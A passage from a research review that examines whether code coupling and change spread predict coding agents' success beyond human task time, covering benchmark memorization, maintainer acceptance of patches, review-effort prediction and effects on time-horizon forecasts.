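*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) found other reasons why several agents can outperform one. On randomly chosen projects, letting the main agent delegate work raised the share of tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on some hard tasks. When rebuilding a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the tests, and the same model with helpers passed 77%. But a single agent passed 75% when instructed to study the original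 program's behaviour first and check against it at the end, so most of the difference on that task came from how carefully the agent checked its work. An experiment on splitting work among agents must hold such checking constant to attribute a result to coupling.

### Changing the code and rerunning the agent

The most direct test would be to rewrite a program to reduce its coupling and give an agent the same task in both versions. No published experiment does exactly this, but the closest one varied how clean the code was.

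In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair behaved the same and had the same architecture and dependencies, but one had far more violations of coding rules and usually more tangled logic. In three pairs, an agent made clean code messier, for example by duplicating logic and merging small functions into large ones. In the other three, an agent cleaned up messy code. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in each version, for 660 runs.

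| Change from messier to cleaner code | All 33 tasks | 14 tasks spanning several modules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hidden tests passed | −0.9 points | −2.6 points |
| Input tokens | −7.1% | −10.7% |
| Returns to files already edited | −33.8% | −50.8% |

The agent used fewer tokens on cleaner code but was no more successful. It already passed about 92% of the hidden tests in the messy versions, which left little room for improvement, so harder tasks might show a difference. The change in input tokens on individual tasks ranged from a 47% reduction to a 44% increase.

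Cleaning up code can reduce or increase the number of input tokens an agent uses. In one project, the cleanup replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that called named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper and used 35% fewer input tokens. In another project, the cleanup added helpers around the central logic but left that logic unchanged, and the agent used 8% more input tokens. Splitting a large function makes each piece simpler, but it can also spread a later change over more places. An experiment that reduces complexity may therefore unintentionally increase spread.

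Refactoring guided by feedback on code quality may also increase coupling. In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), agents refactored code with or without automatic feedback on its quality. With feedback, they removed 90% of the overly long functions in C++ and 96% in Java. But functions that needed too many arguments became 66% more common in C++ and 347% more common in Java. The agents had split large functions into smaller ones that had to pass more data to each other, which is stronger coupling in the sense used by Stevens and colleagues.

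Two SonarSource employees wrote the cleanliness study and its tasks, chose the repositories, and measured cleanliness with a tool the company sells. SonarSource has an interest in the finding that clean code saves tokens. The finding that clean code doesn't improve success is somewhat more credible because it goes against the company's interest.

In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked language models to refactor 5,000 Python programs. They found that the models were 15% to 30% less likely to break programs that had scored well beforehand on CodeScene's code quality score. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which sells the score, so this study also has a conflict of interest. The team compared different programs rather than two versions of the same program, so the result is a correlation. Each program was also a single file of 60 to 120 lines,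 so the study didn't test coupling between files.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) held a later task fixed and varied whether a person or an agent had written the starting code. The share of tasks that agents resolved was up to 13.1% lower when they built on agent-written code. Many traditional measures of maintainability didn't explain the difference. Changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were clearer signals. This fits the idea that agents fail when they lack a particular fact about how code behaves, which general measures of structure may not reflect.

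An experiment on coupling could use two versions of a private program. In the coupled version, six modules would each read the timeout setting and convert its unit, while in the other, a single function would do this for all six. Agents and engineers would get the same request in both versions, and the engineers would be timed. Suppose the engineers needed an hour in the coupled version and 30 minutes in the other. If agents did no worse on the coupled version than on other one-hour tasks, human time would already account for the effect of coupling. If they did much worse, coupling would make the task harder for agents in a way that human time doesn't reflect.

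### Reading a file's neighbours didn't predict success

Mohammadi and colleagues also tried to apply their account to ordinary tasks, where nobody has listed the facts that each edit needs, so they used imports as a substitute. For each edited file, they calculated the share of its import neighbours (the files it imports and those that import it) that the agent had read shortly before the edit. If a file has eight neighbours and the agent has just read two of them, the share is 0.25.

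The score didn't predict success on SWE-bench Verified. Across 122 runs with several edits, its AUC was about 0.49, no better than chance. An earlier version's AUC exceeded 0.92, but only because one of its components depended on how the run had ended. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed that component.

Models may have memorized popular repositories well enough to edit a file without reading its neighbours. Imports may also be a poor guide to the facts an edit needs. On the tasks with secret numbers, import links recovered only 40% of the real dependencies, though the researchers had designed those tasks so that the code could not import the number. Agents also sometimes edit files through a script they have written, and the score misses those edits.

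This result doesn't show that coupling is harmless, because the score measures whether an agent read the code connected to a file, while fan-in measures how much connected code there is. An agent might fail more often on a module with 18 importers whether or not it opened the importers first.

### How memorized repositories distort the evidence

Models clearly remember the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed models the benchmark's task descriptions piece by piece, without giving them access to the code. People then compared the answers with the real solutions and found signs of recall in more than 65% of the tasks for each model. In more than 18%, the model could recall specific changed lines or tests.

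Chen and colleagues then disguised the repositories. They reworded the requests, renamed files, functions and classes, reordered the code within files, and rewrote some of it without changing its behaviour.

| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall | 56.7% | 42.3% |

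For the three models tested on each change separately, renaming lowered success the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points. Agents spent most of their additional steps navigating the code. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

The disguise could have made tasks harder for reasons other than memory, since the new names were less informative (for example, "QuerySet" became "LedgerSuite"). To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. Its success rate was 17.27% (19 tasks) both before and after. This supports memory as the explanation, but a loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only about five tasks, which could be missed by chance.

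Memorization can distort the measured link between code structure and success in either direction. A model that has memorized how Django's modules fit together may edit a heavily imported one without trouble, so a study would underestimate how much coupling matters in unfamiliar code. But a seven-line patch is probably easier to memorize than a 200-line one. Some of the success on narrow patches may come from recall, which would make spread look more harmful than it is.

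In terms of coherence debt, a static measure such as fan-in is at best a rough count of the facts an edit might need, and it leaves out what the model remembers and what the agent has read. The model may already remember many of those facts for familiar code, so two modules with the same fan-in can differ greatly in difficulty. In a company's private code, the agent has to find nearly all of them, so fan-in and co-change should better predict where it will miss something. Nobody has tested that prediction, but researchers could do so fairly easily with the disguised repositories by checking whether the disguise lowers success more on tasks that touch heavily imported code.

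## Evidence from pull requests, maintainers and successive changes

In almost all the evidence on spread and coupling so far, a change counts as successful if it passes a benchmark's tests. In ordinary work, somebody also has to accept the change, and other people or agents then have to build on it. Structure might predict success better by that standard, because a maintainer may notice a broken dependency that the tests miss. But maintainers also reject changes for clumsy style or missing documentation, which can occur as easily in a one-file patch as in one that spans many files, so structure might instead predict success less well.

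### Which pull requests need heavy review

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 33,707 pull requests that coding agents opened in 2,807 public repositories. Developers merged 28.3% of them within a minute and later merged 68.7% of the rest.

Dao and colleagues take the instant merges as a sign that agents do well on narrow, well-defined work, but these merges may reflect how people use a tool more than how good the change was. The instantly merged changes were somewhat smaller than the others, with a median of 68 changed lines compared with 104, and they touched important configuration files less often (7.1% against 18.4%). Which agent opened the request mattered far more. Developers merged 42.9% of the requests from OpenAI's Codex within a minute, and only 0.1% of those from GitHub Copilot. Codex opened about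 65% of all the requests and accounted for about 98% of the instant merges. A minute is hardly enough to review 68 lines, so these developers probably either inspected the change inside Codex before opening the request or didn't inspect it at all.

The main result concerns review effort, which the researchers measured by adding up the reviews and comments each pull request received. They labelled the top 20% "high cost" and trained a model to predict which requests would fall in this group. The model used information available when a request opens, including the number of changed lines and files, the entropy of the change, the file types and the length of the description. They tested it separately on later pull requests and on repositories that were not in its training data.

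| Information used | AUC, later pull requests | AUC, unseen repositories |
|---|---|---|
| All features known at opening | 0.957 | 0.83 |
| Number of changed lines only | 0.933 | 0.65 |
| File paths only | not reported | 0.75 |
| Text of the description, read by a language model | not reported | 0.52 |

In the first test, a maintainer who looked only at the 20% of pull requests with the highest predicted review effort would have caught 69% of those that took a lot of effort to review. Most of that accuracy comes from the size of the change alone. This isn't surprising, since a longer change gives reviewers more to comment on even if the agent did everything right.

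The drop for changed lines, from 0.933 to 0.65, must come from differences between the two sets of test requests rather than from the leakage that random splits can cause. A model with one input mostly ranks requests by size, and it would rank them much the same way whatever repositories it had learned from. Average precision, which rises with the share of high-cost requests in the test set, stayed at 0.87 to 0.88 for the full model even though its AUC fell, so high-cost requests were probably much more common in the unseen repositories.

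For a new project, 0.83 and 0.65 are the safer figures. File paths alone reached 0.75 there, so the kinds of files a change touches seem to matter more than its length. The full model also did better than size among changes of similar length. Among requests with 124 to 324 changed lines, 50.4% of those the model ranked in the top fifth were high cost, compared with 32.9% when requests were ranked by size alone. These percentages appear to come from the easier test on later requests, though, and the full model also uses the identity of the agent. None of the features measures imports or co-change.

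A wide change that attracts twenty comments counts as high review effort even if it is merged, while a maintainer can reject a small change without comment. Size may therefore predict reviewers' workload well but their decisions poorly, which is consistent with the weak results for most size measures in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort*.

Dao and colleagues' closest measure of failure is ghosting, where a person comments on a request, no new commit follows for more than 14 days, and the request is rejected. They report that large changes to several files without a stated plan carried the highest risk. That fits the idea that wide changes are harder, but only about 90 of the 2,364 requests (3.8%) ended this way. An agent also usually needs somebody to pass the feedback on to it, so ghosting may mean that the developer gave up, not that the agent failed.

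Such associations can easily mislead. In one check, pull requests that changed the files controlling automated builds and tests were abandoned less often, but this apparent benefit disappeared when the researchers accounted for which agent had opened the request.

### What developers choose to delegate

A benchmark gives every task to every agent, but developers choose which tasks to delegate, so pull requests can understate how much the width of a change affects success. Suppose an agent would succeed at 80% of a company's narrow changes and 40% of its wide ones. Half of the wide changes are mass renames, at which it succeeds 70% of the time, and the other half need a separate decision in each file, at which it succeeds 10% of the time. If developers delegate all the narrow changes but only the renames among the wide ones, the pull requests will show success rates of 80% for narrow changes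 and 70% for wide ones, even though the agent would succeed half as often on wide changes if it were given all of them.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Developers may make easy one-line fixes themselves because that is quicker than explaining them, which would leave the agent with unusually hard narrow tasks. They may also discard bad results before opening a pull request, so some of the worst failures never enter the data. If wide changes fail more visibly than narrow ones, their failures will be missing more often.

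A forecaster therefore can't use pull requests to estimate how often an agent would succeed if a company gave it every task, but they can help predict review effort in a company that keeps delegating the same kinds of work. Those predictions will stop holding once agents improve enough that developers delegate wider changes to them.

### Maintainers' verdicts on changes that pass tests

METR has avoided this selection problem twice by choosing the tasks itself. In August 2025, it gave 18 issues from two large open-source repositories to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge.

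They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each pull request, or 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. The 26 minutes is about a third of the average time for the original work. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the people who made them were not the maintainers. The agent and its model are also long out of date.

None of the 15 pull requests was ready to merge, so this sample can't be used to test which task properties predict mergeability. Repair time might have been a finer measure of success, but METR didn't relate it to spread or coupling.

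All four pull requests that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. Tests and documentation usually live in separate files from the code, so in many such cases the agent has missed an edit that should accompany the one it made. An import graph wouldn't connect a function to its manual page, but the project's history might, as it did for the PostgreSQL pages that always changed together. Co-change could therefore be more useful for predicting acceptance than for predicting test results, though nobody has checked this.

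In the second study, which METR published in March 2026, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, without being told who had written them. The AI patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and all those in the main analysis had already passed the benchmark's tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this rate, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. Using the adjusted scores reduced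 Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these tasks from about 50 minutes to about 8.

METR breaks the rejections down by model, repository and reason: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the issue. It doesn't report whether maintainers rejected more patches when a task involved more files, more importing modules or stronger co-change. The gap between test pass rates and maintainer approval rates varied between projects, at 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. But one person reviewed all the pytest patches and another reviewed all the Sphinx patches, so the variation could come from either the reviewers' strictness or the code.

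An effect of spread would have been hard to detect in this sample, because the human patches change only about 17 lines on average. Disagreement about which patches deserve merging would also weaken any predictor. If half of all patches were good, and maintainers merged 68% of the good ones and 10% of the rest, a predictor that identified the good patches perfectly would still have an AUC of only about 0.80.

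METR's review records could still support a small version of the missing comparison between human time and code structure as predictors. For each patch, the maintainers estimated how long they would need to write a proper one from scratch. Unlike the labels in SWE-bench Verified, these estimates come from people who know the code well, and anyone can measure structure from the public gold patches. With 95 tasks from three repositories, the comparison would detect only a large difference between the two predictors. But it would test both against maintainers' decisions, which no study has yet done.

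### A benchmark that asks whether a change is fit to merge

Hiring maintainers to review every patch is slow, so the coding company Cognition has tried to turn their standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing the criteria that a change to their own project must meet to be merged. Some criteria are blockers, which means a maintainer would not merge a patch that failed any of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that the later version grades patches with hidden tests and a list of weighted criteria, and that a patch that fails any blocker scores zero.

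Cognition released the current version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), in October. Its reference solutions modify 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, in codebases that are 25% larger. All eight models that Cognition compared scored lower on version 2.0.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
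| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The best score has since risen to 49.1%, which Claude Fable 5.2 reached in November (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The score is a weighted total, and a patch can lose points without failing a blocker, so a score of 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's patches.

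The table may show that wider changes are harder, especially for weaker models, but stricter grading could also have lowered the scores, because Cognition increased the number of blockers per task by 43%. The chances of avoiding each blocker multiply, as do the chances of getting each part of a wide change right. An agent with a 0.9 chance of avoiding each blocker would avoid all of them 48% of the time with seven blockers and 35% with ten. That drop is larger than Claude Opus 5.5's, without any increase in width. Grading the same patches under both sets of criteria would separate the two causes, as would comparing wide and narrow tasks within version 2.0.

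Some of the new criteria do test whether an agent follows links between parts of the code. For one kind of criterion, the request describes a bug in one part, and the same bug exists in a parallel part that the request doesn't mention. An agent that fixes only the first loses credit. The two parts may not import each other, so fan-in could fail to capture the link.

In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle errors in the originals. If the corrections add edits elsewhere, a structural measure taken from the original patch will understate how much of the code a proper solution must change.

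### When one change becomes the start of the next

A merged change can still cause problems later. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using 100 sequences of three successive tasks from the histories of 50 Python repositories. Each agent attempted the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once from its own. The request, the agent and the hidden tests stayed the same, so any consistent difference in results should come from the inherited code.

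Across five coding systems and two models, agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The gap grew to 14.0 points when their code also had to pass the tests from earlier tasks. In 68% of cases, the agent's own earlier code already failed some of those tests. Agents almost never repaired these faults, and only 1.9% of such cases ended with every test passing.

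When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. In the 619 such cases where the agent hadn't already solved the next task by accident, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. By contrast, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* found lower success on agent-written code. Passing the earlier tests seems to matter more than who wrote the code.

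Pan and colleagues then asked which properties of the agent's earlier change were associated with better or worse results on the next task. They looked at 53 cases where the earlier change helped, meaning the agent solved the next task from its own code but not from the developers', and 36 where it hindered, meaning the agent solved the next task from the developers' code but not from its own. The coefficients below give the change in log-odds when a property rises by one standard deviation, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

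| Property of the agent's earlier change | Helped the next task | Hindered the next task |
|---|---|---|
| Touched functions that the next task modifies | 0.77 (0.14 to 1.83) | 0.33 (−0.26 to 1.04) |
| Complexity of the changed code | −0.94 (−2.51 to −0.13) | −0.35 (−2.24 to 1.65) |
| Extra changed lines | −0.32 (−1.04 to 0.30) | 0.18 (−0.65 to 0.99) |
| Affected dependents | −0.22 (−0.85 to 0.32) | 0.39 (−0.42 to 1.72) |
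| Alignment with past co-change | −0.07 (−0.74 to 0.64) | 0.60 (−0.48 to 1.76) |

An earlier change was more likely to help if it had already modified functions that the next task had to modify. An increase of one standard deviation in this overlap was associated with 2.2 times the odds of helping, and with 14% fewer tokens when the agent succeeded from both starting points, probably because the agent had less left to find and reshape. A forecaster can't use this measure directly, because it depends on knowing the developers' solution to the next task.

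The size of the earlier change, the number of dependents it affected and how well the agent's change fitted the project's past co-change did not predict the next result. The coefficient of this fit for the number of tokens used was −0.04 (−0.13 to 0.05), and the other intervals also include zero.

This is weak evidence that co-change has no effect. The estimate of 0.60 for hindering corresponds to 1.8 times the odds, with an interval from 0.6 to 5.8. The data are therefore compatible with a large harmful association, a moderate helpful one or none. The result for tokens is more precise and makes a large effect on the agent's effort unlikely. Pan and colleagues treat this part of the study as exploratory. They examined 24 coefficients, so about one interval would exclude zero by chance even if none of the properties mattered. Four intervals excluded zero, three of them for overlap with the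 next task.

More importantly, this analysis measures success on the next task, whereas most of the evidence in this field concerns success on the change being measured. The analysis included only earlier changes that had passed their tests. If agents often fail when they modify heavily imported modules, the 619 cases would exclude those failures. Dependents could therefore still be a good predictor of whether the first change works, even though they didn't predict the next result.

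Pan and colleagues also measured each property relative to the developers' change for the same task. If the agent and the developers both modified a function that 18 modules depend on, the agent's change would count as average in its number of dependents, however risky that function is to edit. This suits their question of whether agents leave worse code than people do, but it removes much of the variation that would make one task harder than another.

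In one of their cases, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, where an old function name no longer exists. The developers defined the old name once for the whole module, while the agent replaced it only in the places the task exercised. Both solutions passed the tests for that task and the next. But code added later in the project's history relied on the developers' definition, so 8 of 10 tests failed on the third task when the agent built on its own version. No measure, including fan-in and co-change, could have revealed this dependence in time, because the code that needed the definition didn't exist yet. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, since developers working from its version would presumably have written the later code differently.

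The same study could be used to test directly whether structure predicts success, because agents attempted all 300 tasks from the developers' code, in nearly 3,000 runs. Pan and colleagues have released the tasks and run records, so someone could measure the dependents and co-change of each developer patch and compare them with the agents' results on that task. The main weakness would be the small size of many of the projects. Half of the repositories have 14 modules or fewer, so the number of dependents can differ only a little between modules, and a negative result might not hold for a large program.

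## What structure would change in time-horizon metrics and forecasts

Nobody has yet measured whether code structure helps predict agents' success on tasks once human completion time is known. If it does, a benchmark's time horizon depends partly on how many of its tasks involve coupled code, and a forecast made from one mix of tasks can be wrong for another.

### A horizon that depends on structure

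In METR's curve, the log-odds of success fall as human time rises. A structural predictor can enter the same equation as one more term:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t - g s$$

As before, $t$ is human time in minutes, $a$ reflects the agent's ability and $b$ is the slope. The new variable $s$ is 1 for a widely coupled change, such as the renamed timeout setting, and 0 for a local one, such as the delivery-route function. The coupling penalty $g$ is how much lower the log-odds are for a coupled change than for a local change that takes people equally long. Setting the log-odds to 0 gives the 50% horizon:

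$$t_{50} = 2^{(a - gs)/b}$$

Coupling therefore divides the horizon by $2^{g/b}$, whatever the agent's ability.

In this invented example, an agent has a horizon of 240 minutes for local changes, with $b = 0.6$ and $g = 0.9$. Its horizon for coupled changes is $240 / 2^{1.5}$, or about 85 minutes. Of the changes that take a person 240 minutes, it completes half of the local ones but only 29% of the coupled ones.

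A benchmark that reports a single horizon averages over both kinds of task. If coupled tasks make up the same share at every task length, that horizon is the length at which the weighted average of the two success rates is 50%.

| Share of coupled tasks | Pooled horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% | 240 minutes |
| 20% | 196 minutes |
| 60% | 128 minutes |
| 100% | 85 minutes |

The agent is the same in every row. Each additional 10 percentage points of coupled tasks shortens the horizon by about 10%. If horizons double every seven months, moving from a suite with 20% coupled tasks to one with 60% would look like losing four months of progress.

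Real benchmarks differ by more than that. Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, calculate that 14.2% of the gold patches in SWE-bench Verified modify more than one file, compared with 85.6% in the public part of SWE-bench Pro. If every multi-file change counted as coupled, which is a crude assumption because some are simple renames, the invented agent would have a horizon of 208 minutes on a mix like Verified's and 98 minutes on a mix like Pro's.

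The true size of $g$ is unknown. On SWE-bench Verified, three tools built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had log-odds of success between 1.4 and 2.3 lower on multi-file tasks than on single-file ones. But those gaps include the effect of the extra time that wide changes take people, and for one tool the time labels could account for the whole gap. The penalty could therefore be close to zero or well above 0.9.

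Even the invented penalty of 0.9 would shorten horizons by a factor of 2.8, which is modest compared with some other differences between tasks. METR reports in its January note that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks.

### When the mix changes with task length

The example assumes that coupled tasks are equally common at every length. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its horizons, and notes that the types of task that happen to be common at a given length influence them a lot. If coupling varies with length, it can change the trend in measured horizons as well as their level.

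Suppose that none of a suite's one-hour tasks are coupled, that all of its 16-hour tasks are, and that the share rises evenly with each doubling in between. An agent then has to handle tasks that are both longer and more coupled to raise its pooled horizon from one hour to 16. By the time it completes half of the coupled 16-hour tasks, its horizon for local changes is about 45 hours. The local horizon has doubled about 5.5 times, but the pooled horizon has doubled only four times. If the local horizon doubles every seven months, the pooled horizon would double every 9.6 months over this range, then return to doubling every seven months once all the longer tasks were coupled. A forecaster could easily mistake the longer doubling time for a slowdown in AI progress.

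If the longest tasks were the most self-contained, the distortion would reverse, and the pooled horizon would grow faster than the horizon for either kind of work.

### How the coupling penalty might change

Forecasts depend most on whether $g$ stays the same as models improve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the horizon for local changes doubles every seven months, rising from 4 hours to 32 hours in 21 months. The horizon for coupled changes starts at 1.4 hours.

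| Coupling penalty after 21 months | Coupled horizon after 21 months | Doubling time, coupled changes | Doubling time, suite with 20% coupled tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.9 to 0.3 | 22.6 hours | 5.3 months | 6.6 months |
| Stays at 0.9 | 11.3 hours | 7.0 months | 7.0 months |
| Rises from 0.9 to 1.5 | 5.7 hours | 10.5 months | 7.4 months |

If the penalty is constant, coupled work follows the same trend as local work, but 1.5 doublings behind. That is a delay of about ten months if horizons double every seven months, or six months if they double every four. This is small compared with other uncertainties in long-range forecasts. METR mentions a forecasting model in which changing one parameter, how much horizon growth speeds up, can move the arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

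Coupled work catches up if the penalty shrinks, for example because search tools improve. If the penalty grows, the pooled trend overstates progress on coupled work. Training could make it grow, because METR points out that any task a program can grade can also become a training environment, and developers may find it easier to build such environments around local changes. The effects of search tools and training are both conjectures.

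The pooled trend would hardly show which of these was happening. In the example, the doubling time for coupled changes ranges from 5.3 to 10.5 months, while the pooled doubling time stays between 6.6 and 7.4. Ordinary choices in analysing METR's data can produce a difference that large in the pooled figure. A company whose work is mostly coupled therefore couldn't tell from the published trend whether agents were improving more slowly on that work.

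### Data that could show which is happening

To estimate how $g$ changes, researchers would need results on the same tasks from models with a wide range of release dates, ideally in the same scaffold, along with each task's structure and the time it takes a human. They could then fit a separate penalty for each model and plot it against release date. Al-Haque and Johnson similarly suggest applying their method to each agent separately to obtain its difficulty profile.

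Nguyen and Fithian designed a chart that shows the predicted success rate at fixed human times, such as one hour or four hours, against each AI's release date. Splitting each line into one for local tasks and one for coupled tasks would show the coupling penalty directly. Parallel lines would mean that the penalty is constant, converging lines that it is shrinking, and diverging lines that it is growing.

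The chart has to use log-odds, as theirs does, because a constant penalty can appear to shrink when results are plotted as percentages. With a penalty of 0.9 in log-odds, an agent that completes 50% of local changes completes 29% of coupled changes of the same length. With the same penalty, a later agent that completes 95% of the local changes completes 89% of the coupled ones, so the gap shrinks from 21 percentage points to 6.

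No published dataset has everything this comparison needs. Oderinwale found that success falls less steeply for newer models as the number of edited files grows, which hints at a shrinking penalty, but the analysis has no human times and includes no Claude model newer than Claude 4. In METR's original study, success rose at similar speeds on messier and less messy tasks, which suggests a roughly constant penalty if coupling behaves like messiness.

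The public archive of SWE-bench runs that Oderinwale used would allow a first attempt on SWE-bench Verified, but only 71 of the benchmark's tasks have multi-file gold patches. For an agent that solves about half of the tasks, the margin of error on the penalty would be about ±0.5, nearly as large as the changes in the example. Comparing agents on the same tasks would cancel some of this error, so it may be easier to detect a change in the penalty than to estimate the penalty's size. A stronger test would run a series of older and newer models on a benchmark with many wide changes and timed human attempts.

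### Estimating structure before the work is done

The main practical objection to structural measures is that they require a gold patch, which doesn't exist until someone has done the work. Benchmark tasks already have gold patches, so this objection doesn't apply to reporting a model's horizon on a benchmark.

A company that wants to know how well agents will handle its work overall can measure the structure of changes it has already made, as Shayanfar and colleagues recommend for choosing benchmarks. If 60% of its past changes were coupled, it could expect the invented agent to have a horizon of about 128 minutes on similar work, without predicting the structure of any single request. This estimate assumes that future requests resemble past ones and that the company delegates them without regard to their structure.

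The objection applies fully to a forecast for a single new request, where someone has to predict which code the change will affect. There are several ways to make that prediction.

#### Predicting the files from the request

Fattha and colleagues tested how well AI systems can list the source files that a fix will change. They used 105 issues from three Python projects (the automation tool Ansible, the library catalogue Open Library and the web browser qutebrowser) and gave each system the code as it stood before the fix. They scored the lists with F1, where 1 is a perfect score. The last column covers the 83 issues whose fixes changed at least two source files, and gives the average number of these issues for which a system found all of the changed source files.

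| System | F1 | Complete lists, out of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, issue text only | 0.199 | 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, exploring the code with tools | 0.695 | 31.7 |
| Codex with GPT-6.1-Terra, exploring the code | 0.751 | 29.0 |

Exploring the code made by far the largest difference, so a useful estimate requires access to the repository and some computation. Even with both, the best systems found every file in little more than a third of the wider changes. They mostly missed narrative documentation and files that did not exist yet. New files made up a quarter of the files changed in these fixes when tests and change notes are included.

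Memory of the projects doesn't seem to explain the accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.776 on Ansible issues from 2026, which are newer than its training data, and 0.618 on those from 2020. But the 2026 fixes also changed fewer source files, an average of 2.3 compared with 3.5, which probably made them easier to predict.

A forecaster may need only the number of files a request will change, since an accurate count is enough to place the request in a band such as "one file" or "six or more", even if some of the predicted files are wrong. For the 2020 Ansible issues, the published scores imply that Codex listed about 53 source files in total, while the gold patches changed 63. These totals are fairly close, but they don't show how accurate the count was for each issue.

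Other systems get the count badly wrong. In *Skip the Compressor* (2026), GPT-5.6 selected an average of 3.40 files for each of 300 issues, while the gold patches modified an average of 1.86 existing files. Of the files it selected, 37% were correct, and these made up 65% of the files that needed changing. The files were selected for an agent to read, so extra ones did little harm. A forecaster who used the selection to estimate spread would get nearly twice the actual figure.

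Measures of coupling depend more on identifying the right files. Given a list of files, a program can calculate their fan-in and recent change frequency from the existing code and its history. But wrongly including a settings module with 18 importers would change the fan-in far more than wrongly including a module that nothing imports.

#### Using past co-change

Version history can suggest files that the request doesn't mention. *GitCF* (Kitabayashi and Kobayashi, 2026) cites an earlier study of Apache projects, which found that 91% of pairs of program parts that tended to change together had no dependency that a program could detect in the code.

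Kitabayashi and Kobayashi tested such suggestions on 543 changes from 17 open-source projects in which developers had forgotten an edit and made it in a later commit. The best of three methods based on co-change rules included a missing edit among its first ten suggestions in 32.2% of cases. Their method, which also compares the text of past commits, raised this to 40.3%. In one case, developers of the database HBase upgraded a library but forgot to update a rule about its permitted version in another file. The older method ranked that file seventh, and the new one ranked it second because the words "bump", "version" and "thrift" matched earlier upgrades.

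These rates are low partly because the test consists of edits that developers missed. ROSE, the early co-change tool, did better on ordinary changes. But both tools work only once someone has begun a change. The standard procedure described in *Revisiting the Effect of Branch Handling Strategies on Change Recommendation* (2022) takes a set of changed files and adds at most ten more, so it would also underestimate very wide changes. For a new request, a forecaster could ask an agent for the files most likely to change and then use history to extend the list. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) instead lets an agent consult past commits and their linked issues while it looks for the code to change. Neither approach has been tested as a way to predict an agent's success.

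#### Asking the agent for a plan

Many coding agents can write a plan before editing. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that the files and locations to change are among the three most common kinds of content in the plan files of open-source projects. A forecaster could count the files listed in a plan with almost no extra work. According to the study, the most pressing open question is how plan files affect outcomes.

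A plan can correctly describe a wide change that the agent then fails to make. In *Waypoint* (2026), agents carried out 11 of the 18 checkable commitments in their ordinary plans, and 31 of 33 when a tool organised the plan for review. One agent with an ordinary plan passed all the valid tests for its task but left out the web and mobile changes it had planned. The plan would have been a better guide to the width of that request than the patch.

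Agents struggle to identify every file that needs changing, even after working on the code. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) looked at about 400 bugs whose fixes have several separate hunks. The agent's patch included every file that the developers had changed for 75% of the bugs with Codex, 66% with Claude Code, 49% with Gemini CLI and 40% with Qwen Code. Some of the remaining patches may have fixed the bug in different files.

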